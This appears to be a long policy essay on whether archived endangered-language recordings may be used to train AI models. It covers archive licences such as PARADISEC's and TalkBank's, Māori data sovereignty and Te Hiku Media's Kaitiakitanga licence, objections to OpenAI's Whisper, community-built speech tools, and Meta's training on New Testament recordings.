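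Unlike most research data, documentary recordings can contain gossip, sacred knowledge or one side of a land dispute, and anonymising them may be impossible in a community where everyone knows everyone else's voice. Notes on where a plant grows could help loggers or poachers. Outsiders may also profit from what they find, even when a licence forbids it.

Seyfeddinipur and colleagues favour public access as a general principle. They want every restriction to have a reason and, unless the community objects, an end date. They also report that restricting material at first can lead to more openness later, because some people come to want others to hear it.

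This compromise is reasonable for listening but doesn't work well for AI training. The paper says that consent can change and that linguists should revisit it, but an irrevocable right doesn't allow for that. Closing a file after ten years still prevents most future use if the only users are listeners. But a single download in those ten years may be enough for an AI developer to train a model and keep using it after the archive has closed the file.

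### PARADISEC's conditions

PARADISEC has adapted its terms to AI. Its *Conditions of Access* set a default licence, Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike, which requires users to give credit, avoid commercial use and release any adaptation under the same licence. The conditions also say that the data may not go into commercial products. That seems to exclude ChatGPT, but a university could train a model for research and publish it, and a company could then build that model into a product. The share-alike condition would prevent this only if a trained model counts as an adaptation of the recordings, which is legally uncertain.

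The user then makes several promises that are stricter than the licence. Creative Commons lets people copy and share the data non-commercially, but PARADISEC's users promise to copy it only for security or personal use and not to distribute it. They also promise to credit the depositor and the archive in any work based on the data. A linguist can do this in a footnote, but a chatbot trained on thousands of sources generally can't trace a sentence to the ones that shaped it.

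PARADISEC has a separate rule for companies. Those it has given access to password-protected data may use the data to develop algorithms, for example for speech recognition, but "the data themselves cannot be included in models". This rule is hard to apply because a modern speech recogniser is itself a model, trained on recordings and transcripts. If "included" means "used in training", PARADISEC allows companies to develop speech recognition but forbids the usual way of doing so, though they could still use the recordings to test a recogniser trained on other data. If "included" means that someone could extract the recordings from the model, companies may train on them as long as the model does not memorise them.

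The clause's history supports a strict reading for chatbots. PARADISEC credits it to Brian MacWhinney, who wrote it for TalkBank, a collection of databases of recorded speech and conversation. TalkBank's version states that the non-commercial licence rules out incorporating the data in large language models such as ChatGPT. PARADISEC's version does not mention language models, but PARADISEC is unlikely to have borrowed the clause and meant the opposite. A company would have a poor case for pretraining a chatbot on PARADISEC's transcripts, but a better one for using them to build a speech recogniser, since PARADISEC gives that example.

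The rule does not clearly cover non-commercial developers. The sentence about models refers to commercial enterprises, while everyone else promises to use the data for private scholarship or education and not for profit. A doctoral student who trained a small model on the data would probably meet the conditions. It is less clear whether the student could then put the model online, because publishing it would also distribute any data it contains.

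PARADISEC's last rule on AI allows users to put data into a web-based system only if the service gives an assurance that it will not keep the data. For OpenAI, the transcription company Rev-AI and similar services, they must use a programming interface that explicitly allows data not to be stored. The rule applies to routine work such as asking a chatbot to tidy a transcript.

TalkBank has a similar rule and tells users to switch off "improve the model for everyone" for OpenAI and "Help improve Claude" for Anthropic. These settings concern training, but a service can store a conversation without training on it. TalkBank's instructions may therefore not be enough to meet its own rule, and PARADISEC's wording is safer.

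### Whether a model includes its data

A language model trained on Kalamang stories may contain them, even though it consists of numbers rather than readable files, because models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sampled a large amount of output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and identified over 600 passages that it had memorised from its training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. They later found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it occurs many times in the training data.

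These findings suggest that a model trained on trillions of words of web text will probably not reproduce verbatim a story that occurs only once in that text. The risk of verbatim reproduction is greater if a developer builds a model specially for a small language and repeats the little text there is, as happened with about a thousand sentences of Pnar in NE-BERT's training data.

Elsner and Liu (2025), in *Prompt and circumstance*, tested GPT-4o on glossed sentences in seven archived languages, including Arapaho and Tsez, from a collection released by the organisers of a 2023 research competition. The model was poor at completing sentences in these languages, so it had probably not memorised the collection, though it may never have been trained on it.

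A search for copied sentences would also miss AI impersonation of a speaker's voice. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026) is a statement by the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project, written with the researcher Aidan Pine. It reports concern in Indigenous communities that AI tools could impersonate people without their consent, especially those who have died. A synthetic voice can say things the speaker never said, so even when the family would recognise the voice, its sentences may not match any recording.

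"Included" is therefore a poor test for PARADISEC's purposes. It could allow a convincing imitation of a dead singer but forbid a harmless speech recogniser that has memorised a few greetings. A better rule would name the uses the archive wants to prevent, such as commercial chatbots, synthetic voices and models that reproduce recordings.

### A ban or a steward's decision

The Endangered Languages Project, an American non-profit, runs a website of language materials that people have chosen to share. Its *ELP Statement on Our Use of AI Tools* forbids using these materials to train any AI model and says that using them for language models would be "profoundly unethical". The project published the statement after articles, apparently AI-generated, falsely claimed that it was building such models. It argues that contributors trusted it to handle their materials appropriately, and that each community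 should decide whether and when to engage with language technology.

LDaCA's *Access Policy* lets the steward of each collection publish data openly, require users to accept a licence, or approve applicants one by one according to what they plan to do. A steward could therefore forbid AI training, or allow it only for a community's own speech recogniser. LDaCA's guidance advises stewards to check whether participants gave documented consent and whether they limited the format or the audience, but not to ask about AI. In *AI and Language Data*, LDaCA said it was assembling a working party to write a fuller statement in 2026.

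Each approach has a weakness. The Endangered Languages Project's ban is clear, and it protects even contributors who know nothing about AI. But contributors who would be glad to see their language in a chatbot would have to offer their material elsewhere. LDaCA's approach can accommodate them. *Framework for the Governance of Indigenous Data* (Langton, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) gives LDaCA's maxim as "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Yet a steward who chose an open licence in 2015 and has not thought about it since may have allowed AI training by accident. The best default is probably to forbid training unless the steward, after asking the community, has explicitly allowed it.

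Some archivists want to keep control for longer. Lo (2026), in *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol*, proposes that "irreversible" models should have no access to archival collections unless the archive has real control and the material's origin is documented. This addresses the problem that an archive cannot take a file back out of a model. But the institution holds that control, and a speaker's grandchildren may not trust a university more than an AI company. The statement written with Pine goes further and says that community collaborators should own both the data and the models.

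None of these rules physically stops a crawler. An archive can enforce its terms most easily against people who log in, whom it can identify. AILLA says it will publicly name those who violate its conditions, which might deter a linguist but would hardly deter the operator of an anonymous bot. Openly available files are the most exposed. The GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* describes a survey that drew 43 responses from museums, libraries and other cultural institutions. According to a quotation from the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, respondents said that many AI bots ignore robots.txt, the file that lists the pages crawlers are asked to avoid. The survey followed reports of trouble with bots and probably attracted institutions that had experienced it, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

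### Reasoning from what is already public

In Elsner and Liu's experiment, the program analysed each word by sending GPT-4o the word, a translation of the sentence it came from and up to six example sentences from the public collection. Over thousands of words, a program like this can pass a good part of a collection to OpenAI. Researchers can argue that, since the data is already public, one more use raises no new question of consent. PARADISEC's rules, however, would require an assurance that the service did not keep the data.

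The argument is sound as far as secrecy goes, since OpenAI could have downloaded the same files and the experiment probably revealed nothing hidden. In *Concerns about U.S. policies and linguistic archives* (2025), a discussion on a linguists' mailing list, Stela Manova went further, writing that language models had already been trained on everything freely available on the web. A reply signed "Emily" countered that if archives had restricted their data well, crawlers should not have obtained it. Neither writer offered evidence about particular models, but both claims are plausible, and together they suggest that the choice between "open" and "registered users only" matters more now than when many depositors made it.

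The earlier release of a collection is a weak argument that its speakers consented to a new use. If the first release went beyond what they had agreed to, the second does too. Each research team can also rely on the previous team to have obtained consent, so a collection may pass from field notes to an archive, a competition and a commercial model without anyone consulting the speakers again. A new use can also bring new risks. For example, a recording that is harmless to listen to could be used to imitate the speaker's voice.

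A similar defence usually holds for grammars under open licences. The linguist wrote the book and chose the licence, and most of the text is analysis, so it is hard to see who would be harmed. Most of the example sentences are short and dull, and linguists have often chosen them for publication. But the sentences come from speakers, and they may be the most useful part for AI. Elsner and Liu describe work on Kalamang in which a model translated better when given a whole grammar. A later study found that the improvement came from the example sentences, not the grammatical explanations. If so, a developer who wants the grammar for translation mainly wants the speakers' sentences.

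Some researchers may have consent from the individuals they recorded and say that they do not claim the consent of the whole community. This is honest, and it may be all that is possible for a language with millions of speakers, but the lack of community consent is more serious for a people of 300. Individual agreement alone falls short of free, prior and informed consent, and some communities write collective control into their own terms, as Te Hiku Media does in its Kaitiakitanga licence.

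### Whether consent to publication covers training

Suppose that in 1994 a Senavi woman told a linguist the story of the catch rule and said anyone could hear it. The linguist archived the recording and a transcript. The woman has since died, and a company now wants to train a chatbot on the recording and transcript.

If the archive uses ELAR's terms, the company needs written permission from the steward and any other rights holders. The linguist may be both the steward and the only rights holder, and could then agree without speaking to any Senavi person or breaking the archive's rules. If the linguist instead published the story under a licence that allows commercial use, the company may not need to ask anyone. The documents do not show in either case that the storyteller agreed to the training.

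A defender of the company could reply that nobody foresees every use. The people linguists recorded in the 1950s did not agree to digital copies or online catalogues, yet few would say PARADISEC was wrong to rescue their tapes. Someone who says that "anyone" may hear a story has accepted a good deal of uncertainty. If every new technology required fresh consent from people who can no longer give it, much of the archive would become unusable.

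This is a good argument for digitising tapes, because digitisation serves the purpose the storyteller agreed to, which was to let people hear her story and know that it is hers. But the chatbot would probably never name her. It might use her turns of phrase to advertise a loan, and her family could not have the story removed. She might not have minded any of this, but we cannot tell from what she said in 1994.

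Consent to archiving alone does not cover AI training. Consent to open publication covers training only if the speaker had some idea that people might use the recording in this kind of way, which is very unlikely for anything recorded before the 2020s. An open licence may still make the training lawful, but it records the permission of the copyright holder, who is often not the speaker.

Archives and developers can ask for consent rather than guess. The statement written with Pine calls for consent throughout a project and a further decision before anyone releases a model, its training data or synthetic speech. If the speaker has died, relatives or a community authority can decide. The University of Western Australia's *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge* describes researchers who worked with the descendants of a man named Sam, who had given information about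 Wororra culture to Howard Coate. The researchers used Claude to decipher difficult handwriting in Coate's decades-old field notebooks and to compare genealogies. They later directed it to answer questions only from a defined set of sources, including records that the community had approved. They used an existing model rather than training a new one, so Sam's family risked less than the Senavi storyteller's family would.

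Asking stewards for permission takes time, and some will never reply. Developers who don't ask can still collect whatever is openly available, as Meta did when it built speech models from New Testament recordings, apparently against the provider's terms. Careful archives may thus keep the most varied speech out of training data while Bible translations remain easy to get. Linguists making new recordings can avoid part of this problem by asking speakers separately about each use, such as the archive, the open web, a speech recogniser for the community, a commercial chatbot and a synthetic voice. A speaker might well agree to only the first three.

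## Claims of Indigenous data sovereignty

Suppose the Senavi storyteller had agreed in 1994 to everything the company now wants to do, and the linguist had also licensed the copyright. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty would say that the company still lacked permission. In their view, the story and the language belong to the Senavi as a people, so one storyteller and one linguist cannot give permission on the people's behalf.

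### What the claim adds to consent and copyright

Indigenous data sovereignty includes a people's collective authority to decide who may train a model on its language data, and on what terms. This authority does not depend on copyright, which protects particular recordings and texts for a limited time, and it does not end when an individual speaker consents or dies.

Suppose a missionary published a list of 2,000 Senavi words in 1860. The copyright has expired, everyone involved is dead, and the list contains nothing private, so copyright and privacy law would let anyone train a model on it. Under the sovereignty claim, a developer should still ask the Senavi before using it.

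Kukutai (2024) points out in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that individual rights also do little to limit what companies can infer about groups. If 200 Senavi let a company analyse their speech, the company may learn to recognise the accent of the other 2,800, who did not consent.

A people's claim to authority over data in its language is harder to defend for some kinds of data than for others. Elders' stories come from the people's own speakers, who often told them for their descendants. But if a Norwegian learns Senavi and writes a blog in it, the people's authority over the blog would come close to control over who may write in the language. The main statements of Indigenous data sovereignty are about a people's heritage, knowledge and information, so they support authority over the stories much better than over the blog.

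### Where the claim comes from and whom it binds

*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) quotes the first paragraph of Article 31 of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2007. That paragraph gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and their intellectual property over both. Its examples include oral traditions and literatures, but it does not mention data, so it covers a recorded legend more clearly than a recorded traffic bulletin.

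First Nations in Canada have their own data principles, known as OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, and can access it wherever it is. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three principles easier to enforce.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) for Indigenous peoples in general. They complement the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive of sacred songs could meet every FAIR principle and still harm the people who sang them.

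Māori also rely on the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. Kukutai explains that the Treaty upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures, and that New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a *taonga*. The Māori data sovereignty network and the national forum of tribal leaders regard data as a *taonga* too, but New Zealand law has not recognised it as one.

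Many Māori advocates speak of guardianship rather than ownership. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on a workshop in which the technologist Amber Craig described information as a living taonga, with its own life force and genealogy, that people steward rather than own. This differs from the first principle of OCAP, which is ownership. Guardians have to protect data and pass it on, so they lack an owner's freedom to sell it or lock it away.

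| Source | Main content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration, Article 31 | Control over heritage, knowledge and related intellectual property | Not binding in itself, though national laws can give it effect |
| OCAP | First Nations own, control, can access and hold their data | Binding where a law or agreement adopts it |
| CARE | Benefit to the people, and their authority over the data | Binding where a law or agreement adopts it |
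| Treaty of Waitangi | Māori authority over taonga | An agreement with the Crown, which puts no direct duty on a foreign company |
| Te Hiku Media's licence for its speech tools | Conditions based on Māori custom | Binding on those who sign it |

An AI company that has not signed anything therefore faces little legal risk from these documents. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. In *Māori Rights Must Shape AI Future, Says Dayle Takitimu*, Tukaki (2026) reports a call for New Zealand to take account of the Treaty as AI spreads.

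In the United States, federally recognised tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations. Michael Running Wolf, the founder of Indigenous in AI, says in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (2023) that this authority stops at a tribe's borders and that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data. A tribe could therefore stop a researcher from recording on its reservation but could do little about the use of a member's YouTube videos.

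Some communities attach notices to material they do not control. The Passamaquoddy of northeastern North America have added Traditional Knowledge labels to 1890 wax-cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress. These labels are digital tags that state a community's conditions for using the material. Kukutai acknowledges that they are not legally enforceable. They help researchers who want to follow the conditions, but a web crawler can copy the file regardless of the tag.

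### Te Hiku Media's speech data

Te Hiku Media has more control because it holds the recordings itself. It belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes, of New Zealand's Far North, and has broadcast in Māori since 1990. It kept its programmes, including many interviews with elders who were native speakers. In 2013 it met elders and other native speakers at a *marae*, a communal meeting place, and their resolutions led it to begin digital work.

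Te Hiku's staff later began transcribing the archive but found the work very slow, so they decided to build a speech recogniser. To train it, they needed recordings paired with the correct text, so they asked the public to read sentences aloud in an app. According to the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the team collected over 300 hours in the first ten days. Te Hiku also had 3,500 hours of partially labelled audio from native speakers.

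Te Hiku attributes its success in gathering data partly to the trust it had built over decades as a tribal radio station. This is plausible, since volunteers recorded 30 hours a day, a remarkable rate for a language with few fluent speakers. A foreign company with the same app might have collected far less.

Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Context that the organisation had turned down several companies that hoped to commercialise the data. "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori," Jones said. In the 2022 slides, Mahelona argued against giving companies the data, saying that they would profit from it and Māori would have "the privilege of being 'saved'".

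### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku shares its tools under its Kaitiakitanga ("guardianship") licence. It describes itself as the guardian of the data rather than its owner, and promises that any benefit will go back to the source of the data.

The licence has several versions. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface that lets other software use its speech recognition. Te Hiku may grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values, and those who submit data remain guardians of that data. Kukutai lists the prohibited uses: surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. Users must sign a legally binding agreement before getting access. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, for its transcription service, also forbids using the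 service to build Māori language models.

The contract avoids a gap in the law because a court only has to decide whether someone who signed it has broken it, not whether a people can own a language. But it cannot bind a company that copies Māori audio from a public website without signing it.

The licence's terms are also vague. Te Hiku calls it a "living license" that will evolve, and Te Hiku decides what fits Māori custom. A company's lawyers would not want it to build a product on such terms. Te Hiku would probably answer that a guardian needs discretion, and that a fixed list of permitted uses written in 2018 would not have covered chatbots.

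Te Hiku has also received data under conditions. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) describes a project using recordings that had already been broadcast. Nobody may make money from access to the recordings or reuse them beyond what the parties agreed, and a review must check whether the tools handle dialects and old names better. These conditions are much easier to apply than the condition "consistent with Māori values", perhaps because both parties knew exactly what the recordings were for.

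### Whisper and the objections to it

OpenAI released Whisper, a free multilingual speech recogniser, in September 2022. It had trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori (0.2% of the total). The Māori audio was more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in their first ten days. OpenAI probably used software to identify the languages. Such software often mislabels small languages, so the real amount of Māori may be lower.

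Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded with *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. Their main questions were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make and openly release something new from the data (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI has kept the dataset private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 1,381 hours include Te Hiku's broadcasts.

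Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, told Context that data is like land and that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over it will be "re-colonised". Jones said that generative AI could help revive Indigenous languages but was concerned that a non-Māori organisation had released a speech model in Māori. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment.

In OpenAI's defence, it released the model for free, so Māori developers could use it too, and it is unclear whether training on the audio broke any law. Not knowing whom to ask would be a weak excuse in the case of Māori. According to *Māori Data Sovereignty*, an Open University case study, a set of Māori data principles had been public since 2018, and anyone who looked up Māori speech recognition would soon have come across Te Hiku.

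The land comparison works only up to a point. When a settler takes a field, the previous owners can no longer farm it, whereas Te Hiku still had all its recordings after OpenAI trained Whisper. Māori stand to lose influence over how machines speak and write their language, and perhaps income from tools they could have sold. Those losses are real, but they depend on how people use Whisper, and copying the audio alone does not cause them.

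### Speech models that communities control

Te Hiku kept improving its own speech recogniser. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the recogniser's training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and its word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or added words per hundred spoken, fell from 27% to 10%. The team had also switched to a newer type of model, so the extra data does not explain the whole improvement.

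Te Hiku's language specialists refused to release one version of its speech recognition model, even though it had a lower error rate than its predecessor. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce *wh* as *h*, while speakers elsewhere usually pronounce it as *f*. In the Far North they say *hakarongo* (listen) but write *whakarongo*. Earlier versions had handled this difference, but the new one sometimes spelled words as they were pronounced, turning *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can mark tense, but the specialists were willing to accept that error because either word was grammatical.

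The engineers suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, because an *h* sound in English usually corresponds to the letter *h*. They added about 90 hours of recordings from the public app, with many regional accents, and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between Māori and English. The fault went away, but they made both changes together, so it is hard to say which one fixed it.

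A developer who looked only at the average error rate would have released the faulty version, but Te Hiku had a strong reason not to because it answers to the five northern tribes. This case is good evidence that speakers should help test a model, but weaker evidence that they must own it, since a company that employed northern speakers as testers and listened to them could have caught the same fault.

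A newer project at the University of Waikato began with the question of ownership. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori text-to-speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) describes how Te Taka Keegan, a professor there, and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, agreed to be the speaker, and the researchers paid her. They recorded her reading from books, then from a list of sentences and rare words provided by a Māori linguist. After cleaning the recordings, they had 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, far less than the hundreds of hours developers typically recommend.

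Vowel length can change the meaning of a Māori word, as in *keke* (cake) and *kēkē* (armpit). Eng got much better results by first converting the text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of the language, than by giving the model plain letters. The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. In a test, 68 fluent speakers told the real voice from the synthetic one 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some listeners were Katipa's relatives, so strangers might have done worse.

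Keegan says that the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective and her role is to protect it for her grandchildren. He has therefore not published the model, although most developers would have considered it enough to get her consent and pay her. He is discussing the model's guardianship with her three iwi.

The voice still depended on outside help. Google paid for some of the work, with no conditions attached, according to Keegan, and a Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing. In Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026), Keegan defines sovereign AI as "keeping the technology within your own environment". The model can run offline on a local computer, so the iwi could presumably keep using it if the donations stopped.

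Keegan hopes each iwi will eventually have its own language model, trained on its own people's speech. This would be much harder, because at 100 words a minute, Katipa's recordings contain about 46,500 words, far too few to pretrain a useful chatbot. An iwi would probably have to adapt a model that a large developer had already trained, perhaps partly on Māori text taken without permission. The iwi could control the adapted model, but this would not solve the problem Keegan set out to solve.

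### Ten questions for companies

Te Hiku can refuse a company because it has its own engineers and archive. Smaller communities may have only the company's sales pitch to judge it by. The June 2026 statement that the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project wrote with Pine gives them ten questions to ask. Several concern permission, including how a company obtains consent before it builds or publishes a model, where its data came from, how it treats material in the public domain, and how its policies fit OCAP and CARE. One question cites Meta's release of speech models without consulting any speakers.

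The statement's remaining questions cover whether qualified speakers test a model before release, who takes part in weighing its risks, and how a company responds when a community objects. They also cover how communities are paid and what the company has already done for Indigenous languages.

Developers of large models will probably find the question about public-domain material the hardest to answer. A company with a contract for 50 hours of new recordings can easily say where they came from, but one that has trained on billions of web pages may not know which ones contain a small language. Because the statement carries no penalty for bad answers, it should be most useful before a partnership, when the company still needs the community's agreement.

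The statement also advises communities not to rush into partnerships, to decide first what they want the technology for, and to protect online material from scraping. It warns that companies may demonstrate a tool in English and let people assume it will work as well in their own language.

### The Hula platform

*Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a website of the same name where people translate English sentences into Hula, also called Vula'a, a language with about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. Members of a WhatsApp group about the language were discussing a long-running Bible translation and wondered whether AI could speed it up. One of them, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, built the site with AI coding tools.

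An administrator uploads English sentences, and volunteers write translations, which they can also record. The group's administrators review the translations and send unclear ones back with comments. So far 77 translators and four reviewers have produced 12,124 sentence pairs. The reviewers approved 91% of sentences after one translation. The first 2,000 sentences took two weeks, and a later batch of 1,500 took three days.

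Translators, most of whom live in the village, earn 0.10 kina per sentence from a prize pool funded by Hula people in the cities, who tend to have more money and use the language less. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina. The technology has cost less than US$20 in total.

Olewale and colleagues propose a scale that rates community involvement by who started a project, who designed it, who runs it and who controls the data. At level 1, outsiders consult the community but do the work themselves. At level 5, the community does all four. They put Vavanagi at level 5 and a project on Tsuut'ina, a First Nations language in Canada, at level 4. Vavanagi is their own project, and two of the three researchers are at the University of Melbourne, but the project's origins on WhatsApp and its local funding make the rating believable.

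The community's possession of the data, in the OCAP sense, is less complete because Vavanagi stores it on Firebase, Google's cloud service. The community decides who may use the data but does not physically hold it. This may be a sensible compromise for $20.

Vavanagi shows that a small community can collect training data on its own terms, but it has not yet produced a language tool. Its developers plan to build a translation model and then a speech recogniser. The English prompts limit what a model can learn about Hula life from the data, though the developers say the platform could later collect oral histories, songs and place names.

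### Who may decide for a people

A company that wants to ask permission has to know whom to ask. The Hula had an existing group with administrators, and Te Hiku belongs to five named tribes. But 84% of those tribes' members live outside the Far North, so a radio station in Kaitaia may not know what they want.

Māori institutions also make different choices. While Te Hiku was turning companies away, Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission, worked with Google to improve the pronunciation of place names, as Tukaki (2026) reports in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy*. Keegan wants individual iwi to make these decisions. Differences between dialects give this some support. 1News' *'What is real?* (2025) lists four regional forms of the word for "listen", and a single national voice would have to use just one of them.

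A company could exploit such differences by approaching one body after another until one agreed. To prevent this, the June 2026 statement includes a question for companies about how they check that the speakers they work with have a mandate from their community. This makes the company responsible for checking, but it does not settle which body has the mandate when two claim it.

Uncertainty about who can decide how a language's data is used is a poor reason to ask no one for permission. Governments with disputed mandates still sign treaties and negotiate with companies. A reasonable rule would be to ask permission from the body closest to the data, such as the iwi whose elders made the recordings, and to consult a national body about uses that affect the whole language.

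Members may also reject their representatives' decisions. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru calls Māori voice recognition colonisation even when Māori build it, and says that traditional stories warn against recording the voice. On that view, Te Hiku's recogniser is a form of colonisation. But Taiuru apparently wants words to be shared more freely, and criticises Māori who coin words for new technology without sharing them or who charge people to use a dictionary.

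Some members of an Indigenous community may want fewer restrictions than others. Suppose a Māori speaker wants to sell recordings of her voice to an American company. If collective authority extends to her everyday speech, her tribe could forbid the sale, and a principle meant to protect the tribe from outsiders would restrict one of its members. Supporters of collective authority could reply that she learned the language from others, and that a synthetic version of her voice would affect them too. These reasons seem to justify consulting the tribe, but not giving it a veto over ordinary speech. The case for a veto is much stronger for an ancestor's chant or a family's genealogy.

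### The cost of refusing

Refusing to share language data can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Te Puni Kōkiri, New Zealand's ministry for Māori development, describes Geneva, who relies on assistive technology to communicate and could not use it to speak Māori because it had no Māori voice. For her, any decent voice would have been an improvement, whoever owned it. Te Hiku admits that when communities withhold knowledge for fear of exploitation, they may also keep it from their own people and interrupt its transmission.

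Te Hiku has responded by building the tools itself. It offered to help with a voice for assistive devices, and *Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for te reo Māori and ‘Ōlelo Hawaiʻi* (Keith, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) describes its work on Māori and Hawaiian voices. These voices are designed to run on small devices, without a powerful server or a foreign company's cloud.

Jones also disputes how useful outside tools are. In a 2024 article on Scoop, a New Zealand news site, he complained about their Māori pronunciation and said the bigger problem was the lack of proficient speakers among their developers. However, IEEE Spectrum reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity now give fluent written answers in standard Māori, so the objection about quality is much weaker for everyday writing. It still applies to dialects and probably to most smaller languages.

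Few peoples could follow Te Hiku's example. Mahelona's 2022 slides mention $15 million in funding, and Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population. A people of 300 with no engineers might have to choose between a company's tool and no tool. The group may still reasonably refuse the tool, especially if it would divert money from teaching children the language, but it would give up more by refusing than Te Hiku does.

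### Open science

The scientific case for open archives also applies to speech technology. Outsiders cannot properly check Te Hiku's error rate of 10% without the test recordings, and a student in Samoa who wants to build a recogniser for a related language could learn a lot from 5,000 hours of spoken Māori. Te Hiku has benefited from openness, since it built its first recogniser on free software from Mozilla. The Waikato voice relies on open-source software too.

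Mahelona argues that open resources mostly help those who already have money and computers, and writes that "open doesn't always work for us." In the slides, Mahelona compares donating recordings to Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, with the removal of artefacts to museums in the 18th century. Mahelona also notes that governments took Indigenous land for national parks in the name of the public good.

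The comparison with museums is partly unfair to Common Voice, because people choose to contribute their voices and can keep copies. But Mahelona is right that equal access does not bring equal benefit. If Te Hiku published its recordings, OpenAI could train on them within days, while most Māori groups could not afford to. Using open software while keeping recordings closed is also consistent, because programmers chose to give the software away and it does not contain the voices of anyone's relatives.

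Te Hiku could meet much of the scientific need without opening the archive. For example, it could let visiting researchers run a model on its test recordings and publish the scores. It already accepts requests for access, although *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) says that Te Hiku's team is small and prioritizes Indigenous communities and those who support them.

### Withdrawing data from a trained model

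If a people keeps authority over its language data after a model is trained, it should be able to reverse its earlier decisions about that data. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, a user called mmitchell asked for OpenAI's Whisper to be retrained without Māori. A reply explained that Hugging Face could not do this because only OpenAI had the training data.

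The reply suggested blocking Māori output instead. Whisper predicts the language of the audio before transcribing it, and a user can set the probability of "Māori" to zero. But this does not undo the training, and everyone who runs Whisper would have to make the change. Māori speakers would also get transcripts in some other language, which the critics were not asking for.

OpenAI could retrain Whisper without the Māori audio if it could identify all of it. This would be expensive and would not affect copies of the old model that people had already downloaded. Mahelona, who joined the discussion, asked to know which data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how it was obtained, a request that would be easier to meet.

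Withdrawing data is much more practical if the developer never distributes the model. People use Te Hiku's recogniser through its interface, so if a family asked Te Hiku to remove an elder's recordings, it could retrain the model and replace the old version for everyone at once.

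## Reported cases of data use and faulty output

Few peoples have a large archive of their own recordings like Te Hiku's. *Faithful Transcription*, by Le Ferrand, Hauser and colleagues, reports that for many endangered languages the largest source of transcribed speech is a reading of the Bible. Meta has trained speech models for more than a thousand languages on such readings. In other reported cases, people have blamed AI, sometimes without good evidence, for books, encyclopedia articles and disaster notices that speakers of the language could not understand.

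### Meta's New Testament recordings

*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project (MMS). The team took recordings and texts of the New Testament from two Bible websites and from Faith Comes By Hearing, an American religious non-profit. Some chapter recordings were 43 minutes long, too long to train on, so a program matched the audio to the text and cut it into verses of about 12 seconds. To find bad matches, the team trained a speech recogniser on half of each language's verses, used it to transcribe the other half, and discarded verses whose transcripts differed too much from the printed text.

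This left 44,700 hours in 1,107 languages, an average of about 40 hours per language. PARADISEC holds less than half as much audio. Meta built one recogniser for all 1,107 languages and a separate synthetic voice for each. The recogniser made less than half as many word errors as Whisper on the 54 languages that both cover.

Nearly every recording has a single reader, usually a man. According to *MaSS* (2019), which describes an earlier collection from the same non-profit, only native speakers take part, though some recordings are acted versions with up to 25 voices. To build each synthetic voice, Pratap and colleagues chose one recording and removed passages that seemed to have several speakers. The result will usually sound like one particular person who agreed to read scripture aloud. Tatuyo, one of the project's languages, has only a few hundred speakers, according to Meta, and they would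 probably recognise the reader.

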